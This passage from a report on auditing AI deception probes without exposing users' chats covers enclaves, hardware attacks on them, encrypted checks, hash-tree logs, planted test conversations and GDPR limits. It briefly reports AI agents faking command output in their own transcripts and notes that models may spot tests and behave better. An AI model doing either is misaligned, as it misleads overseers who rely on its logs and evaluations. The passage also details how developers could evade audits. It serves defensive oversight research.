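An enclave makes it easier to measure how often the grading model is right, because the auditor could add 1,000 experimental transcripts with known answers without showing them to the developer. If the model graded 77.5% of them correctly and was equally accurate on real conversations, the correction formula given earlier would estimate the probe's precision to within about four percentage points.

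### What attestation proves

A valid attestation report proves that a genuine chip loaded software with particular hashes. The auditor also has to know which program produces those hashes. If the source code is public and everyone who compiles it gets an identical file, the auditor can compile the code and check the file's hash against the report. The chip's lowest-level software remains secret, so everyone has to trust Intel or AMD for that part.

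Google's test fell short of this in three ways. Some of the code for running the model was proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or limit it to approved functions. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI, one of the evaluators, knew about the proprietary code and accepted the setup.

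Even perfect attestation verifies only the program, not the data it receives. If the developer supplied only 10,000 of 10,899 flagged conversations, the enclave would not detect the omission. It also can't distinguish a real transcript from one the developer invented, so proof that the input is complete and genuine has to come from outside the enclave.

Attestation doesn't show that the output is harmless either. Suppose the auditor's hidden code returns three counts, each between 0 and 10,899. There are about 1.3 trillion possible combinations, enough to encode any ten-digit phone number. The list of approved functions wouldn't prevent this, because the code would release only the counts that both sides had agreed to. Hiding the auditor's code therefore conflicts with the developer's duty to protect users' privacy.

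The two sides could resolve this by hiding only the grading instructions. The enclave would apply them to one conversation at a time and accept only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Public code would then count the "yes" answers and add noise to the total for differential privacy. One conversation could change the count by at most one, whatever the hidden instructions were.

### Deployments so far

OpenMined's first audits of this kind used real users' records but did not run in an enclave. They grew out of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and technology companies formed after a terrorist live-streamed his attack on two New Zealand mosques in 2019. In 2023, OpenMined installed its PySyft software at LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, four outside researchers submitted questions about how users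 had interacted with the platforms' recommendation systems. PySyft returned differentially private answers, and the researchers never saw the logs.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a project that examined whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured suggestive videos. It reports that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive ones, and that the arrangement removed the need for extensive legal review.

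However, the platforms could refuse any question, and they set the privacy budget, so a company could choose a small one to make an embarrassing answer less precise. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to cooperate with important research they would rather decline.

OpenMined first tried an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test of GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset, both public stand-ins for confidential material. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Participants wanted something like a web browser's lock icon to show that a result was sound, without all the technical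 detail.

Google DeepMind's test, announced in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), used real secrets. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks, had never run on any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private set. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Legal agreements and code review were again the main bottleneck. The enclave itself slows computing by less than 5%.

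AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them by hand, which they could do because no user had written the prompts. In an audit of flagged conversations, they would have to leave the judging to the grading model.

Medical researchers have a similar problem, since the data they want to test models on belongs to patients. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that runs medical AI models on patient data inside an enclave without exposing the data or the models' code.

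Google's 2025 system for studying AI use comes closest to the audit described above. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (sysdesign-wiki, 2025) explains how Google applied it to Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, analyses text inside an AMD enclave, and the system releases only a noisy histogram. The privacy guarantee has an epsilon of 1 and, unlike URANIA's, covers everything from one user. Google also publishes the code and signatures, so outsiders can check which analysis ran. An auditor could use the same design to grade flagged conversations.

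An audit also has to test the model that people actually use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1 in an enclave and is designed to let users verify later that they are talking to a model that passed. But *Cove*, a 2026 proposal for audits involving several parties, points out that existing systems need a custom protocol for each type of audit. Checking a deception probe on users' conversations would require a new protocol, since none of these projects has tried it.

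### The hardware attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the kinds of enclave that these projects use. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham demonstrated Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated WireTap and, with the company Synkhronix, TEE.fail. All three attacks require physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Enclaves affected | Result | Cost of equipment |
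|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Read and changed protected memory on Intel; defeated attestation on AMD | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Extracted the key that signs attestation reports | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted signing keys; passed off unprotected work on Nvidia chips as protected | Under $1,000 |

Someone with a signing key can make an ordinary computer look like an enclave running the approved software. Battering RAM and WireTap work on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works on the type in current servers. It also applies to the processor technologies used in the projects above, which were Intel TDX in Google's 2026 test and AMD SEV-SNP in the 2024 trial and the Recorder system.

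Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks like these, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. Nvidia said that physical security, together with protections such as Intel's, reduces the risk to its chips. These answers make sense for an ordinary cloud customer, because the cloud company guards the building and would lose a lot of business if it attacked its own machines.

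### When the developer owns the machine

An auditor can't rely on that reasoning if the developer under examination owns the machine. The developer can open the case at any time and can easily afford the $1,000. Trask and colleagues argue that, unless the chip's secrets leaked, a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to defeat an enclave. The 2025 attacks show that a machine's owner can extract those secrets without the manufacturer's help. In Google's test, Google owned the model and the cloud service and ran the attestation service. There is no sign that Google tampered with anything, but AVERI had to trust that it wouldn't.

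If the developer tampered with the enclave, it would mainly harm the auditor. Users would lose little extra privacy, because the developer already has their conversations. The developer could read the hidden grading instructions or invent the results. The 1,000 transcripts with known answers wouldn't expose invented results, because the developer could run the whole test honestly and change only the count of confirmed flags.

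If the auditor accepted reports from any genuine chip, a developer would need to break only one, which it could buy for the purpose. The auditor should therefore insist on a particular chip in a known place. It could also inspect the machine before the test, seal the case and keep someone in the room.

Another option is to rent the enclave from a company with no stake in the result, as the 2024 trial did with Microsoft's cloud. This protects the auditor better but puts users at more risk, because the developer has to send their conversations to that company's building, where a physical attack could expose them.

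Gloria Z (2026) considers it unclear whether the security assumptions behind enclaves are acceptable for monitoring AI, in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, outlines a design that needs no chip that both sides trust. Powerful computers do the heavy computation, while much simpler devices handle security-critical tasks, such as hashing and comparing data. The design may still use seals and signing keys, but never as the only defence against tampering.

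A developer that wanted to cheat could delete the worst conversations before encrypting the rest, which is easier than attacking a chip because it takes no equipment and fewer accomplices. Attestation is more useful against carelessness and minor cheating. If an employee ran last year's version of the test, or quietly changed the grading instructions after a bad result, the hashes would no longer match.

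### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption doesn't need special chips. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the machine's owner learns nothing even with full access to its memory. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces SealCall, which uses homomorphic encryption to let an outside service check what an AI agent is about to do without seeing the user's data.

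Suppose an agent is about to email a price quotation. A computer that the user trusts turns the user's instructions, the proposed email and the relevant history into a list of numbers, then encrypts the list. The outside service compares it with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted similarity scores. The user's computer decrypts the scores and blocks the email if the highest exceeds a threshold.

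On 1,252 proposed actions, SealCall's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.840 out of 1. It wrongly blocked 11.2% of the safe actions. The system reached the same decision with and without encryption in all 760 comparisons, so encryption did not reduce its accuracy. An encrypted check took 0.176 seconds, roughly 9,000 times as long as an unencrypted one, which took about 19 millionths of a second.

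That is still fast enough for a small set of conversations. One processor thread could score all 10,899 flagged conversations in about half an hour, not counting the time to prepare them. Luo and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which does the same calculation as a linear probe. It was more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.913, and took 0.043 seconds. But a probe scores every token, so at that speed one thread would need 43 seconds for a 1,000-token conversation and more than five days for the flagged set.

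Replacing the grading model would be much harder. A more complex scoring method took about 15 seconds per action, and a language model does far more arithmetic than that. SealCall avoids the problem by reducing each case to a short list of numbers, but this loses some of the meaning. Luo and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios in which the action stayed the same and only the user's permission changed, for example by naming a different recipient. Each scenario had a safe and an unsafe case, both tested in two wordings, and SealCall did not get all four right in any scenario. Detecting deception depends on the same kind of comparison, between an agent's claims and its log.

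SealCall also assumes that whoever holds the decryption key is honest. That is reasonable when users hold the key to protect themselves, but in an audit of flagged conversations the developer would hold it. The developer would prepare the numbers, decrypt the scores and tell the auditor what they were, and the auditor would have no attestation report to check.

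## Whether an auditor can tell that something was left out

All four methods protect users by narrowing what the auditor sees, and a developer could use the same narrowing to hide its worst cases. Several things can go wrong:

- The developer withholds flagged conversations.
- The developer changes the probe or raises the threshold before the audit, so that fewer conversations count as flagged.
- The developer alters records, for example by rewriting an answer or lowering a score.
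- The probe never flags the deception. In the earlier example, it misses 100 of the 1,000 deceptive conversations.

Even an honest developer will miss some cases, so finding a missed case isn't evidence of cheating. A developer can also withhold flags, change thresholds or alter records either carelessly or deliberately.

### How investigators found missing transcripts

The METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the attack on Hugging Face could measure how much their transcripts left out because they had a separate record, a copy of the message board that the agents had used to coordinate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board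 and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each message's author. The results suggested that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and found that they covered roughly 30%.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in their collection. They learned only on this last visit that some agents had faked the output of commands in their own transcripts.

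Wijk and colleagues don't suggest that OpenAI hid anything. But they could measure the gap only because the message board was a second record, which OpenAI had not filtered in the same way. An auditor of flagged conversations would need a similar second record. Billing records could show roughly how much people had used the model, but not what it had told them.

### Committing to the log

A developer can create a second record in advance by committing to its log. This means giving the auditor a short code that fixes the log's contents without revealing them. The usual tool is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree:

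1. When a conversation ends, the developer hashes its text together with a secret random number, which stops anyone from identifying a short conversation by guessing its words. It then hashes the result together with the probe score and the probe's version number. This second hash is the conversation's entry.
2. The developer hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash remains, called the root.
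3. It sends the root to the auditor.
4. Later, the auditor picks entries at random. For each one, the developer hands over the conversation, the score, the random number and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root.
5. The auditor recomputes the root. If anyone has changed the conversation or its score, the result won't match.

With 10 million conversations, the path has 24 hashes, totaling 768 bytes. The developer has to send roots often, perhaps every hour, because it can rewrite anything it has not yet committed to. The auditor has to keep its own copy of each root. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's CloudTrail protects cloud logs with hashes but relies on Amazon as the operator, an arrangement that fails when the operator is a party to the dispute.

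Because the tree hashes the text separately from the score, the developer can reveal every score without revealing any conversations. The auditor would receive 10 million text hashes and scores, less than 400 megabytes in total, and use them to rebuild the root. It could then count the scores above the threshold. If it counted 10,899 and the developer had handed over 10,433 conversations, 466 would be missing.

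Auditors will be unable to open some entries because users have deleted the conversations, and a dishonest developer could blame users for its own deletions. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that could prevent this. It builds a hash tree for each user's account, and both the user and the developer sign the root. When a user deletes a conversation, the system replaces the conversation's hash with one that records the deletion. The developer couldn't do this alone because it would need the user's signature. For 21 kilobytes of text, the security data adds only 0.9% to storage. But the system is a prototype, and every user would need a signing key.

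A commitment lets an auditor detect later changes to the developer's log, but it doesn't show that the log is true. About 7% of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation contained command output that the agents had faked, and a hash tree would have preserved that output unchanged. If a developer drops a conversation before logging it, the tree contains no trace of it.

### Running the probe again

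A developer could log a low score for a conversation that the probe had scored high. To catch this, the auditor can run the probe again on randomly chosen entries. The developer would commit in advance to hashes of the model, the probe and the threshold, so it couldn't use different ones for the audit. It could still update the probe during the year but would have to commit to each new version, so the auditor would see when it had changed.

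If the developer had falsified 466 of the 10 million scores, the auditor would have to check about 64,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one false score. For 40 false scores, it would have to check about 720,000. Nobody has to read these conversations, and the computing costs less than it did the first time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model typically processes existing text 3 to 10 times as fast as it generates new text.

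Scores from rerunning the model won't match the old ones exactly, because its calculations can come out slightly differently each time. The auditor and developer therefore have to agree on a tolerance. If they allowed a difference of 0.02, the developer could lower a score from 0.905 to 0.895, below a threshold of 0.9, and the auditor couldn't prove anything was wrong.

A matching score also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a provider could make up a text, run it through the model and record internal values that match. A developer that replaced a lie with a truthful answer before logging the conversation would pass this check, and only the user's own copy of the conversation would reveal the change.

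### Planting conversations in the traffic

An auditor can get such copies by opening ordinary accounts and planting conversations in the traffic. Some of these conversations only need to trigger the probe. Deception probes often flag fiction, so the auditor could find stories that reliably score high, plant them, and check whether they appear in the log and among the flags. If the developer had dropped 4.28% of flagged conversations at random before logging them, an auditor who planted 69 such stories would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

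The auditor can use other planted conversations to measure how much deception the probe misses. The auditor could set up an email account, ask an agent to clear it with a tool that doesn't work, and compare the agent's final report with what is still in the account. Suppose 2,000 such tasks produced 100 false reports, and the probe flagged 90 of them. The auditor would estimate that the probe catches 90% of lies like these, give or take six percentage points. This estimate might not apply to kinds of deception the auditor hadn't thought to provoke.

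A developer that hid only its most damaging cases, such as the 40 in which the model steered customers to one company's products, would not remove the auditor's test conversations. The developer might also recognise the auditor's accounts, as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. The model could also pick up signs of a test and behave better.

Planting conversations can also harm users, as the CLIOPATRA attack on Clio showed, so a developer has a legitimate reason to limit how many an auditor can plant.

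### The IMMACULATE design

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines commitments with undercover queries to catch companies that charge for one model and secretly run a cheaper one, or that bill for more tokens than the model produced.

The company first publishes a hash of the model it claims to run. With each answer, it also sends a hash that commits it to the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. The auditor sends queries as an ordinary customer, then reveals its identity as soon as an answer arrives and demands a proof. The proof shows how far the committed scores differ from those the claimed model would give at full precision. Small differences are normal, but a cheaper model produces many more large ones. The company can't switch to the claimed model after the auditor's demand because it has already committed to its scores.

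In tests on four open models, storing and committing to this data slowed the service by 0.3% to 1.0%. A proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, but a few thousand proofs are enough. If the company cheats on 10% of queries and the check exposes just 1% of the cheating answers, the number of queries that gives a 95% chance of catching it is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

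The actual check did better than that, detecting at least 1.3% of answers from a lower-precision version of the model and at least 42% of answers from a smaller model.

This small number of queries is enough because a company has to cheat often to save much money. Guo and colleagues assume that the company cheats at least 10% of the time and can't tell the auditor from other customers. A developer that wanted to hide deception could cheat much less often. In the running example, it could conceal all 900 correct flags by falsifying 9 in every 100,000 scores. If the auditor had the same 1% chance of exposing each falsified score it checked, it would need about 3.3 million queries, or a third of the number of conversations.

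The design would be more useful for confirming that the developer runs the agreed probe on all its traffic. The developer would commit to a probe score with every answer, and the auditor would demand proof for a few thousand of them.

### Looking for deception the probe missed

To find lies that the probe missed in real traffic, the auditor has to look at conversations that it didn't flag. Suppose the auditor reads n of these, chosen at random, and finds no deception. The highest rate of deception that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

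(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 conversations, p is 0.1%. Among the 9,989,101 unflagged conversations in the example, that allows for roughly 10,000 misses, although the true number is 100. Reading the 3,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take the auditor 500 hours, and they still couldn't tell whether the probe caught 90% of deceptive conversations or only 8%.

The true rate of cases among unflagged conversations is about 1 in 100,000, so the auditor would have to read about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one case. This would take 50,000 hours, or 25 people working for a year, and would expose conversations that nobody had reason to suspect.

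A grading model could do most of the reading. If it caught 90% of lies and wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest conversations, it would have to process about 333,000 conversations. It would pass on about 333 false alarms and three real cases. People could read all of these in under 60 hours.

But the grading model might miss the same things as the probe. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues used a language model to search the transcripts for deception, and its first search missed the faked command output. They discovered it during follow-up work, then searched specifically for tampering and found at least 96 affected transcripts.

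The auditor can also search where misses are most likely. With every score available from the hash tree, it could take the 1% of unflagged conversations that scored closest to the threshold, about 100,000, and sample only from those. This is a form of stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the conversations into groups and samples some groups more heavily than others. The benefit depends on how many of the 100 misses are in the top 1%:

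| Misses in the top 1% | Conversations to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 80 | about 3,700 |
| 10 | about 26,000 |
| 1, as if the misses were spread evenly | about 95,000 |

With 80 misses near the threshold, the auditor would need only about an eightieth of the original sample. This assumes the probe gives fairly high scores to most of the lies it misses, which is plausible for familiar kinds of deception but not for a kind the probe barely detects.

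Sampling near the threshold makes misses easier to find but doesn't put an upper limit on their number. If the auditor also read 3,000 conversations from the other 99% and found no misses, that 99% could still contain nearly 10,000. To rule that out, the auditor would have to read far more low-scoring conversations or assume that low scores indicate honesty, which is part of what the audit is supposed to test.

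### Which methods allow which checks

The four disclosure methods differ in how many of these checks they allow:

| Check | What it can catch | Transcripts | Cluster summaries | Noisy statistics | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree | Withheld flags, later changes to records | Yes, with special hashing if redacted | Totals only | Totals only, with a special proof | Yes |
| Running the probe again | A changed probe or threshold, false scores | Only with access to the model | No | No | Yes |
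| Planted conversations | Gaps in the log, some missed deception | Yes | If there are enough to form a cluster | If there are enough to exceed the noise | Yes |
| Random sample of unflagged conversations | Missed deception | Yes, but it exposes many users | No, the cases are too rare | No, the cases are too rare | Yes, with a grading model |

Redacting names from a transcript changes its hash, so the auditor can no longer match it to the hash tree. To avoid this, the developer can hash every word separately, each with its own random number, and build the conversation's hash from those. For each word it removes, the developer then gives the auditor only the hash. The auditor can confirm that the rest of the text is original, but not that the removed words were names.

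With cluster summaries, the auditor can check whether the cluster sizes add up to the number of flags in the tree, but only if the developer also reports how many conversations it left out because their clusters were too small. Even then, the developer could move an embarrassing case into a vaguely described cluster without changing the total.

*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) points out that a dishonest developer can also bias a count and blame the difference on the noise. Its solution is to have the developer prove that it drew the noise fairly. The developer first commits to a series of secret bits. The developer and the auditor then generate a public coin toss for each bit, which neither can control, and the developer flips the bit if the coin lands heads. The noise is the total of the resulting bits minus its expected value. The developer can't steer the noise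 because the coin tosses come after the commitment, and the auditor can't subtract it without knowing the secret bits.

This makes the noise larger. By Biswas and Cormode's formula, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million require about 1,450 bits. The resulting noise has a standard deviation of 19, compared with 1.4 for ordinary Laplace noise. Noise of that size hardly matters in a count of 10,899 flags, but it would hide a count of three severe cases.

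An enclave allows all four checks without anyone reading a conversation. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an auditing program that hashes each file it receives and ties the hash to the attestation report. If an enclave compared such hashes with a root the auditor already held, it could detect missing conversations, which attestation alone can't do. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends storing an enclave's results in a log that makes later changes detectable, so a developer couldn't secretly delete an unwelcome result.

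### Redactions in the auditor's own report

Auditors also leave things out of their reports, often because the developer asks them to. METR has begun to state whether these redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states at the start that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. Wijk and colleagues made a similar statement about OpenAI's redactions. Earlier, METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, and judged that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked.

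METR acknowledges that its statement mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant, and that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to them. Any company could also have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, and one with something to hide could have used that option.

A redaction statement covers only material that the auditor saw, so readers can't learn from it whether the developer withheld anything from the auditor. An auditor of flagged conversations could address this by also publishing the number of entries in the hash tree, how many it asked the developer to open, and how many the developer failed to open.

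### A trial with known omissions

A controlled trial could show how well each method works against someone trying to hide something. A developer could run it on conversations from staff or volunteers who agreed to let outsiders read them. A referee would add transcripts in which the model had knowingly lied, then prepare 40 versions of the data. The referee would leave eight versions unchanged and alter the rest in one of four ways, with eight versions for each: removing flagged conversations, changing the probe or threshold, altering records, or adding lies that the probe scores low.

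Half the removals and alterations would happen before the conversations entered the hash tree, so commitments couldn't detect them. The number of added lies would also vary, because every team would probably miss them at 1 in 100,000.

Four teams of auditors, each using one disclosure method, would examine all 40 versions and report what was wrong with each, if anything. They wouldn't know how many versions the referee had tampered with. Even if a team caught all eight cases of one kind, the referee could be 95% confident only that the team's true success rate was above 69%, so the referee might need more versions to distinguish between methods that performed similarly. The eight untouched versions would show how often each team accused an honest developer.

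If the enclave team detected omissions about as well as the team that read transcripts, there would be little reason to let outside auditors read users' conversations for that purpose. If only the transcript readers noticed the altered records, a developer could no longer argue that summaries or statistics were an adequate substitute for transcripts.

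## What data-protection law allows

The volunteers in such a trial would have agreed to let outsiders read their conversations. Ordinary users have not agreed to this, so a developer needs another legal ground for showing their conversations to an auditor.

Suppose a woman in France tells a chatbot that she has multiple sclerosis and asks it to check the leaflets of two medicines for interactions. The chatbot reads one leaflet and says it has read both, and the probe flags the conversation. The developer's Irish subsidiary replaces her name with a code and wants to show the transcript to a nonprofit auditor in the United States. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the subsidiary is the controller of European users' personal data, the party that decides why and how to use it.

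### Whether the transcript is still personal data

The GDPR covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A transcript labelled with a user's code is still personal data for the developer, which knows whose code it is. Whether it is personal data for the auditor depends on how courts apply a 2025 Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruling that also involved an outside auditing firm.

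The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should be compensated. According to the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the board sent 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, each labelled with a random code that only the board could trace to a name. After five complaints, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, reprimanded the board for not telling people that Deloitte might receive their data. The board replied that the comments were not personal data when Deloitte held them.

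The CJEU held that coded data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. It may not be personal data for a recipient who can't undo the coding or identify people by other means, such as cross-checking. But if the recipient might pass the data to someone who could identify them, it is personal data for that transfer and for anything the new holder does with it. The court sent the case back to the EU's General Court. The ruling concerns a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the court interprets that regulation and the GDPR in the same way.

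The law firm Skadden's *In a Landmark Decision, EU Court Clarifies When Pseudonymised Data Is Not* (2025) welcomes the ruling as opening up more uses of data, provided that organisations assess and document the risks. However, a chat transcript is harder to make safe than the comments Deloitte received. Those were short answers to seven questions, and the board had filtered and grouped them. A chat can run to thousands of words about someone's job, family and health.

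The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, has drafted a more detailed test. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of details that belongs to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that depends on that person's own data and could affect them.

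Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. If it fails any of them, the developer has to assess whether someone could actually identify a person. The woman's transcript almost certainly fails the first, because no other conversation has the same combination of details. It could fail the second if she described her job in similar terms on LinkedIn, and the third if a colleague recognised her and learned of her illness.

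The chance of identification has to be insignificant in practice, not zero. But the EDPB expects developers to consider hackers, rogue employees and the user's acquaintances where they might get access, and warns that AI agents will make identification easier. It also doesn't treat a contractual ban on identification as equivalent to a legal one, so an auditor's promise not to identify anyone can only supplement technical protection.

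If one person in a dataset is identifiable, the whole dataset is personal data unless the developer handles that person's record separately. By the earlier estimate, about eight of 400 redacted transcripts would still contain an identifier. For a 95% chance that none of the 400 contained one, the filter could miss identifiers in no more than about one transcript in 7,800.

The draft isn't final. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

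EU legislators may also change the rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, under which data would not count as personal for one company merely because another company could identify the person. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* warns that detailed records of people's activities could then fall outside the GDPR when held by a company that knows those people only by codes, even if another company could identify them.

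The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected that change on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council wants to keep the current definition and add a provision on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says the new Article 25a reflects the SRB ruling and the EDPB's draft. The privacy group noyb disagrees. Critics of the Council's text say it would regularly put user IDs and other pseudonyms outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts a position. It had not done so by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

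Even if redaction makes the transcript anonymous for the auditor, it remains personal data for the developer, who therefore needs a lawful reason to use it for an audit.

### Finding a legal basis

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. Consent is the simplest, but the developer would have to ask each user, and users who agree to an audit may differ from those who don't.

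A legal obligation is another basis, but only if it comes from EU or member-state law. An American court order, such as the one that made OpenAI hand over ChatGPT logs, doesn't qualify, and neither does a contract with an auditor. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo a yearly independent audit and give the auditor access to all relevant data. This could apply to a chatbot if the Commission had designated it as a very large search engine, but the audit would cover a deception probe only if the company used the probe to help meet its duties under the Act.

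A developer that volunteers for an audit would therefore probably rely on legitimate interests. This legal basis applies only if the developer has a real and lawful interest, using the data is necessary for that interest, and the user's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

Checking whether a monitor catches lies is clearly a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show, because the developer has to explain why a less intrusive method wouldn't work. If an enclave could measure the probe's precision accurately enough, the developer would struggle to justify showing anyone 400 transcripts. Its best argument is that a grading model makes mistakes that only human readers can measure. That would more easily justify having people read a small sample to check the grading model than having them read every flagged conversation.

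The balancing test depends partly on what users could reasonably expect. A lawyer for the developer could argue that the audit benefits users. The chatbot misled the woman about a medical check, and she has a lot to gain from a monitor that works. A few readers bound to secrecy would see her words without her name, and none of them would make a decision about her.

A lawyer for the woman could reply that she wrote privately to a machine about an illness and had no reason to expect a stranger to read what she wrote. Most of the other flagged users would lose privacy only because of a false alarm.

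The EDPB counts it in a company's favour if the company anonymises data immediately and deletes the originals. A developer under audit might have to keep the originals, because the auditor needs some of them to check the redactions and the hash tree. Users also have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests. If many objected, the auditor's sample would no longer represent all flagged conversations.

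The Council's version of the Omnibus could make this easier for developers. Its Article 88bis would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest when they process personal data for AI, according to noyb's account in The Paypers. A developer would argue that auditing a live monitor is part of operating an AI system. But legitimate interests would not be enough to justify processing information about the woman's illness.

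### Illness and criminal offences

Under Article 9, a company can't use data about someone's health, religion, sex life or certain other subjects unless one of ten exemptions applies, and none fits a voluntary audit well. Legitimate interests is not one of the ten. The woman could give explicit consent, but if she had been asking about her father's illness, she couldn't consent for him. The exemptions for substantial public interest, public health, and research or statistics each need a basis in EU or national law.

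The CJEU has held that if a company can't process the sensitive and ordinary data in a dataset separately, all of it counts as sensitive, so the developer can't treat the illness as a minor detail. The developer could remove the illness from the transcript, along with the medicine names, which might reveal it. An auditor could still see that the chatbot had opened one leaflet and claimed to have read two. But if the chatbot had lied about the disease itself, these cuts would remove the evidence.

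Removing identifying details also counts as processing health data. The EDPB presumes that anonymisation shares the legal basis and exemption of the earlier processing if it is part of the same activity and has the same purpose. To rely on this presumption, the developer would have to show that its original exemption was valid and that preparing transcripts for an audit was part of running the chatbot.

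The Omnibus includes a new exemption for sensitive data used in developing and operating AI systems, and the Council has added safeguards to it, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. In the Commission's original version, a company would have to remove any sensitive data it found, or keep it from third parties if removing it took disproportionate effort. An independent auditor is a third party, so the exemption might let the company monitor conversations about illness but not show them to the auditor.

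Data about criminal offences is subject to Article 10, which is even stricter in that it has no exemption for consent. A company can use such data only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or member-state law authorises it. If a user asked the chatbot whether to confess to a theft, the developer would need such authorisation to show the conversation to an auditor. It is less clear whether Article 10 covers an admission that no authority has investigated.

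A developer could leave conversations about illness and crime out of the sample, but users are especially vulnerable to deception on those subjects. An auditor who saw only the remaining conversations could report the probes' precision on them, but would have to say that it might not apply to medical or legal questions.

### Whether an audit fits the original purpose

A company that collects personal data for one purpose can use it for another only if the two purposes are compatible, the person consents, or EU or national law permits the new use. Regulators judge compatibility by how closely the purposes are related, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist.

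If the developer told users that it monitors conversations for safety, an audit of that monitoring is closely related to the purpose they were told about. The user's illness and the involvement of an outsider weigh against sharing the conversation with the auditor, while replacing identifiers with codes and redacting the text weigh in favour.

The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible purposes if the company has suitable safeguards. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on research in April 2026 to try to give researchers more clarity, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. An audit that checks one company's claims might not count as research, even if it uses scientific methods. Noisy counts fit the provision on statistics more easily, because nobody uses them to make decisions about individuals.

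### Processor or controller

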